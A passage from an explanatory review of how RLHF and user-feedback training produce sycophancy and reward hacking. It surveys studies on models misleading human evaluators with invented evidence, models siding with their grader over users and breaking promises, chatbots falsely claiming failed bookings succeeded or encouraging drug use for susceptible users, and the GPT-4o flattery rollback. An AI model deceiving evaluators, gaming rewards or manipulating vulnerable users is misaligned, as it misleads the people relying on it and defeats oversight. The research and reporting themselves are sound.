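The study does not rule out preference data as a source of sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity. Other AI models that had themselves been through preference training also wrote many of the sample answers used for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy they trace to fine-tuning could have come from that earlier preference training. Developers also often use AI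 judges to build preference data for open models, so the results may reveal little about human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the choice of model used to generate preference data can itself lead to sycophantic agreement.

AI judges can reward agreement because of how developers describe what they want. In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote two sets of grading instructions for each value, one that emphasised it and one that favoured its opposite. To emphasise social harmony, it instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

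The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model using these judges. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values. This gap of 2.95 percentage points was up from 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still growing. A model trained with neutral instructions scored 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The researchers had selected the values to produce an effect; among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that poorly worded instructions can make a model more sycophantic without human raters, but not how often this happens in practice.

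Their third experiment involved no training. It tested the effect of giving a model a profile of the user, which many assistants now receive along with each question. The researchers gave 14 models messages from invented users who made false, debatable or unverifiable claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message.

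None of the messages contained a claim the researchers considered valid, so the experiment cannot show whether profiles make models agree with everything more often or only with mistakes. The profiles were also clearer and more relevant than what an assistant usually knows about a real user. Even so, better preference data would not necessarily remove this source of sycophancy, because the effect depends on what the model is told when it answers.

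### Whether the ratings reflect preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question our assumption so far that a rating records something the rater wanted. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold or made them up on the spot. They looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

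The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to a judgement formed on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for inconsistency and interpreted them themselves, so the counts do not show what share of all ratings are meaningless.

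In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points lower on average. Random inconsistency would largely average out over many raters, but a systematic difference like this would not. In the small groups of raters typical of RLHF, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

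This shows that the choice of raters can change the labels a model learns from, but not whether the new labels are better, because there was no independent measure of harm. Some of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing such raters would improve a reward model.

The PluriHarms ratings concern harmful requests, so they do not measure whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. But when a rater has no firm view on which of two answers is better, small cues may decide the choice, possibly including agreement with the user. Developers could ask people to rate some pairs twice, then check whether the preference for agreement appears mainly in the choices that changed.

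## The experiment on models that learned to mislead evaluators, and the attempt to replicate it

Most of the evidence so far concerns raters or reward models. To find out whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, researchers have to train a model and ask people to check its work from before and after. Wen and colleagues did this for reading and programming. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, although the models were barely more accurate, and they accepted wrong answers much more often. In December 2025, three other researchers reported serious faults in the training. When they corrected these faults in one of the experiments, the model became more accurate instead.

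### Capable evaluators with little time

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. From the four answers to each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithm problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

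The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, on sample answers and then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, taken from an earlier experiment, and a general one on Chatbot Arena votes.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a hurried evaluator. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with real evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The reward imitated human approval well, but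 it didn't come from a model trained on human ratings, which ordinary RLHF would use.

Thirty-five people from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, judged the reading answers. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to read the question, the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped those who were careless, cheated or made too many mistakes in training. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

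These people had relevant skills, so they were not lay raters in the usual sense, but they lacked time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Even a professor of literature would not have had enough time to read it properly within a three-minute limit. The study did not compare people of different ability, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show how much expertise would have helped.

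### More approval without more correct answers

Evaluators stated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. The table shows how their verdicts on 250 questions per task changed after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
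| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per setting. Such large increases are unlikely to be due to chance, though the programming result is less certain because only ten people took part.

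After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. If about half the answers were correct, they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers and only about half of the right ones. Their effort did not fall after RLHF. In reading they used the full three minutes both before and after, and in programming they spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. More of the reading evaluators were also completely certain that a wrong answer was right after RLHF than before.

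As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. These models did become more accurate. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, are therefore the likely reason that people missed more errors. The control also showed a drawback of rewarding only the final answer. Because the model gave weak reasons for its choices on the reading questions, many evaluators said they were unsure.

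### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to find out what had misled them. On the reading task, the models had invented evidence even before RLHF, but much of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about what would happen if money went to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with quotations full of invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less. One argument from before RLHF had begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made it easy to reject.

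Evaluators of programs relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test, but afterwards they could pass all three to five that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The reward explains this, since a program that handled two easy inputs earned full marks whatever it did with harder ones.

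The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators could not easily find the fault by reading the code and had to rely on tests. Nothing in the reward obviously favoured unreadable code, which suggests something else in the training contributed.

Such programs can mislead developers as well as evaluators, so Wen and colleagues also tried to detect them from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Their method did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. This may be because the sleeper agent could write correct code but had learned not to, whereas the RLHF model may have been unable to solve the problem.

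That comparison was part of a larger claim. Earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, with special prompts, data or rewards. Wen and colleagues said that theirs had emerged unintentionally from a standard RLHF procedure, which their critics dispute.

### Questions about a story the model had not received

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe trying to extend the experiment using AI feedback. They first repeated the reading task with the general reward model and, as in the original experiment, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each favored one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The original team's model had a similar bias before any reinforcement learning, choosing B on 88.5% of questions.

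Chandna and colleagues suspected that the cause was in the code. The program cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers.

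Neither the model nor the reward model could therefore work properly. In the first section's worked example, problems arose when correct answers were hard to produce, and here they were close to impossible to produce on most questions. A model that had only the first page of a story could hardly quote evidence from page eight, so it had to invent some, and a reward model without the story could not detect that the quotation was false.

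The model may still have been able to work out some correct answers. The control model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness improved at reading. If its stories were cut in the same way, it must have learned something from the fragments or from the wording of the questions and answers.

Chandna and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they complain that the original paper mentions none of this. An appendix lists what the reward models received, and the story is not on the list, though a reader would have to notice its absence. Nothing in the list shows that the program had cut the stories for the model.

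The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit encouraged dense code, which could explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

### What happened with the full story

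Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model and made three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which could not handle such long inputs, with Llama 3.1. And they had the model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and arguing afterwards, as in the original. In another run they kept the new model and the written reasoning but withheld the story, as before.

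| Run | Story | Accuracy after RLHF | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, Llama 2 | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| All three changes, Llama 3.1 | Complete for both | 72% | No |
| New model and reasoning only | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | Little better than chance | No |

With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. This is the opposite of the original result, and it shows that a reward model trained on ordinary people's votes can make a model more accurate when the necessary information is available.

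Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. But when they removed the story again, accuracy stayed low without falling, so the new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. They did not test these two changes separately. Each run took about three days on eight expensive processors, and they had a small academic budget.

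They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rose while correctness hardly changed. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance while its reward kept rising would fit that claim, and would be reward hacking in the sense used in earlier sections. The run without the story therefore does not show that a model trained this way would be harmless.

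The new prompts instructed the reward model to reason and to decide whether the answer was correct, and they described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story. Invented quotations had been one of the main ways the original model misled people, so helping the reward model recognise them is a sensible precaution. But it means the rerun tests a better procedure as well as the original one without its faults.

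The largest gap is that the new model's answers were evaluated only by computer. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to fool its reward model before it can learn to fool people, so a human study is less necessary if the reward model is not fooled in the rerun. That is reasonable, but a model can become both more accurate and more persuasive. At 72% accuracy, the new model still gets more than a quarter of questions wrong, and people might find those wrong answers harder to catch than before. Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain any model with the task-specific reward or on the programming task.

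### A bug or a deliberate weakness

The original researchers replied that the weaknesses in the reward models were intentional. They wanted to study the effects of flawed supervision, so they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They had not asked the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They considered the results unintended because the model had learned from flawed reward models and then misled real people, who have different weaknesses. They also said that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still do it.

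The defence justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the model in training. Many real raters judge answers without the documents needed to check them, as ChatGPT's users did with its web searches. A reward model without the story is a fair, if extreme, imitation of such a rater. But a rater's lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer the question. Companies generally want their models to have the information they need, and a developer who found that a model had no access to most of the text it was answering questions about would fix the problem.

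The reply also describes the experiment as a "model organism", a model that researchers create to study a fault, much as biologists study a disease in mice. Such experiments are useful, but they show what can happen under chosen conditions. The original paper presented the effect as something that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", which is a claim about what happens in ordinary training. The reading experiments no longer support that claim. The missing information affects the programming experiment less, but its reward came from two easy tests rather than a reward model trained on human ratings.

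None of this changes what Wen and colleagues measured in people. Capable evaluators judged real answers with the whole passage in front of them, and they accepted many more wrong ones after the models were trained. However artificial the training was, it had this effect without anyone telling the models to mislead. The effect came from a reward that depended on how an answer looked to a judge who had no means of checking it. A lay rater comparing two explanations of a drug interaction may be in nearly the same position, though most raters can check at least something.

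The critics also accept the general risk. They say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback, which they regard as a different problem from training on paid annotators' ratings.

### When the judge has the information but not the ability

Another way to test the risk is to give the judge all the information it needs but not the skill to use it reliably. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did this with AI judges instead of people in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by reading each problem and the complete written solution and judging whether the final answer was correct. The smaller model could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

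The model soon surpassed its judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. Accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising, as the model increasingly wrote wrong solutions that the judge accepted. An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking. The researchers could see the peak only because they had the correct answers, so developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

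This experiment avoids the main objection to the reading task, because both the model and the judge had the whole problem. It also comes closer to testing a lack of expertise, because the judge was limited by its mathematical ability. But an AI judge can miss errors that people would catch. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model wrote a fluent solution that gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31, and the stronger judge accepted it, though a careful human rater would probably have noticed the error. Training with an answer key raised the small model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while training with the judge left it about the same.

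*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined misleading language rather than wrong answers. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction score rose sharply, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead. These measures do not show whether readers believed anything false, but they are consistent with training that rewards making a good impression.

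### Models that side with their grader

In all of these experiments, a model could learn to mislead its judge without knowing that a judge existed. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for this with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls it reward-seeking and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

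To measure this, the researchers changed a model's beliefs and observed what it did. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

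gap = (how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (how often it uses the style when users prefer it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. If the model were told only what the grader prefers, it might adopt that style because it inferred that users prefer it too. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

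Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When neither party was the grader, the gap between the two changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

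The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
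| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty evidently depended on what it had learned would earn a reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

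Two checks suggest that the method measures something real. Models the researchers had trained to please one party mostly sided with that party, although the model trained to please users did so less reliably. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The same kind of training raised the gap in a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15.

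The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on fictional documents could have changed the models in other ways. The study also provides no direct evidence about lay raters, because the documents described an automatic grader for code and OpenAI aimed its o3 run at improving capabilities rather than pleasing people.

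Reward-seeking matters for lay feedback because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, a reward-seeking model whose grader makes mistakes could pursue what looks correct over what is correct. The models in the reading experiment had to find persuasive arguments by chance before the reward could reinforce them. A reward-seeking model that knew its raters had three minutes and no medical training might anticipate which errors they would miss, including errors that had never come up in training. Nobody has yet tested this with human raters.

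## Training on users' own ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but never isolated how much those ratings contributed to the problem. Experiments with simulated users, and results from companies that train on live conversations, give a better idea of how training on such ratings affects a model.

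### What OpenAI changed

The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations.

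Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what that signal was or how much weight it lost.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal puts a candid answer one point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total reward 0.4 points towards flattery. The starting model gives the two answers equally often, and τ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1. With any one change, the trained model flatters less than 1% of the time, so tests of each change alone would find nothing wrong. With two changes it flatters 12% of the time, and with all three, 88%.

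In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o could raise this reward too easily. He argues that when training combines several rewards, the model improves on the simplest one. Lambert was writing from outside OpenAI, but his account fits the company's description of the update.

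### A launch decided by the users who tried it

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had staff try the model by hand, and checked its safety. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The automated tests and the A/B test generally looked good. In a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

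The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. Good ratings confirmed that people liked the answers but didn't show whether the answers were good.

Some staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process did not test for it. The company had to choose between favorable measurements and a few people's impressions. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

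The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

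Users' complaints therefore helped to expose the fault that users' ratings had helped to hide. The people who complained were not necessarily typical, but they could explain what was wrong and compare examples with one another, whereas someone in an A/B test sees one pleasant answer at a time and clicks a button.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, improve its automated and A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

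### Why the cause remains uncertain

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that retrained the same model without the thumbs signal to measure the difference.

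The thumbs signal alone does not easily explain ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the March version that OpenAI restored was reportedly sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among those updates. They report that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs signal was new in April, as OpenAI stated, something else had already made the model sycophantic.

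Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The company published no figures showing how sycophantic the model became or whether its factual accuracy changed. The incident is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a company about whether a model is ready for release, but weaker evidence about how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected the model in training.

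Some people in the field suspected OpenAI of making the model flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Lambert thinks the flattery resulted from an error in training and measurement, and reports that the people who shape model behaviour at the leading companies are not trying to increase retention.

### When the rater is the person being pleased

Unlike most annotators, users rate answers about their own essays, marriages or business plans, so any praise in those answers is directed at them. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that letting people rate answers to their own prompts encourages sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suspect the same.

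Users also tend to rate an answer before they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of this with a chatbot that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. An AI model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings for training. When the simulated shoppers rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One trained chatbot falsely told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the products had that resolution.

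The researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated shopper gave only after learning how the purchase turned out. The AI model that played the shopper also simulated the outcome, independently of the chatbot's advice, so raising false hopes could not improve the chatbot's ratings. Two hundred people then each tried one of the two chatbots and rated it twice, once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

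| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

On the value scale, buying a product without the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. But the researchers had assigned the participants' shopping requirements, and the chatbot's answers were written in advance. The participants also lacked information rather than expertise. A shopper finds out a television's resolution soon after unpacking it, whereas someone who takes poor medical advice and recovers anyway may never learn that it was poor.

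### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model. Other AI models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly trained the Llama model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual good or bad ratings instead of preference pairs.

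| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Approval of a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
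| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

People who seek emotional support probably wouldn't all reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues then simulated mostly users who didn't reward it. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while behaving properly with everyone else. It could tell the groups apart by a short background on each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the backgrounds differed in other ways.

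Annotators are less exposed to this, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. If 2% of raters reward an answer and 98% penalise it, a model that cannot tell them apart gets less reward on average by giving that answer. A model that can identify the 2% gets the most reward by giving the answer only to them. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has this kind of information about its users.

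Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better. One of the two safety datasets was HH-RLHF, whose raters slightly favoured agreement with the user, so it may not have been the best choice.

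The second remedy was to have GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked well in every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this. In the emotional-support and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

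Standard tests missed much of the damage even without the added safety data. When 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users cannot show

The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users would reward, so the experiments show the effect of training on such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues concede that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience. The susceptible users also probably rated more consistently than real people, who seldom rate anything and may click for reasons unrelated to the answer. In a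 real product, the signal from 2% of users could be too weak to learn from. Companies also combine users' ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did, while these experiments used only the ratings.

Repeating the experiment with vulnerable people would be unethical, so the best real-world evidence comes from journalism. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases extend well beyond the few days of the April update, and nobody has shown that training on ratings caused them. Mental health professionals told the reporters that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. A susceptible group of 2% is therefore plausible, although someone who is vulnerable to bad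 advice won't necessarily rate it highly.

### What Meta learned from hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports results from training on the heart reactions that users can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

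| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The largest gain is from 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula directly, a fall of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

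The "bye" figures show reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their answers became more cheerful but did not get longer.

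The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone. They did not report whether the trained models made more factual errors. Still, their study is the clearest published case of training on ordinary users' reactions making a model better liked but no more helpful by annotators' standards.

A different team at Meta tried similar signals for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models. Seven of the eight released after the public launch increased both the number of people using the characters and how much they used them. But the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, so these gains cannot be credited to users' ratings.

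Nie and colleagues decided not to use thumbs ratings and similar signals directly in reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers over useful questions. Users also often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common. The researchers compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some kinds of conversation also received more positive ratings than others, so a reward model could score well by recognising the topic instead of judging the answer.

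The team used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose which sample answers to train on. It was also cautious because of what happened with its twelfth model. That model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts according to a reward model, but in a live test, Meta's measure of how much each user engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. The researchers now aim for a win rate of around 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

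### When users can check the result

Programmers can judge better because they can run the code. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trained its code-completion model on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. It had apparently learned when to make no suggestion, which would be hard for an annotator to teach by comparing two suggestions.

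Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether users keep the code is a better sign of quality than an immediate thumbs-up, although they can also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

Composer also learned to hack its reward, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account. It learned to issue broken commands to avoid a bad score, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask too few questions, because a question earns no heart. Composer had the opposite incentive, since a question contains no code for a programmer to reject.

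### The case for listening to users

Users' ratings are cheap and cover questions that no company would think to give its annotators. Annotators also follow researchers' priorities, which may not match what users care about. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Meta's character chats, predicted thumbs-ups ranked the models in mostly the same order as annotators' preferences did.

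Users' written replies can provide more information than a click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in such replies, including requests for clarification, in two large collections of real conversations. Training on what the replies said, as well as whether they were positive, improved answers to short questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

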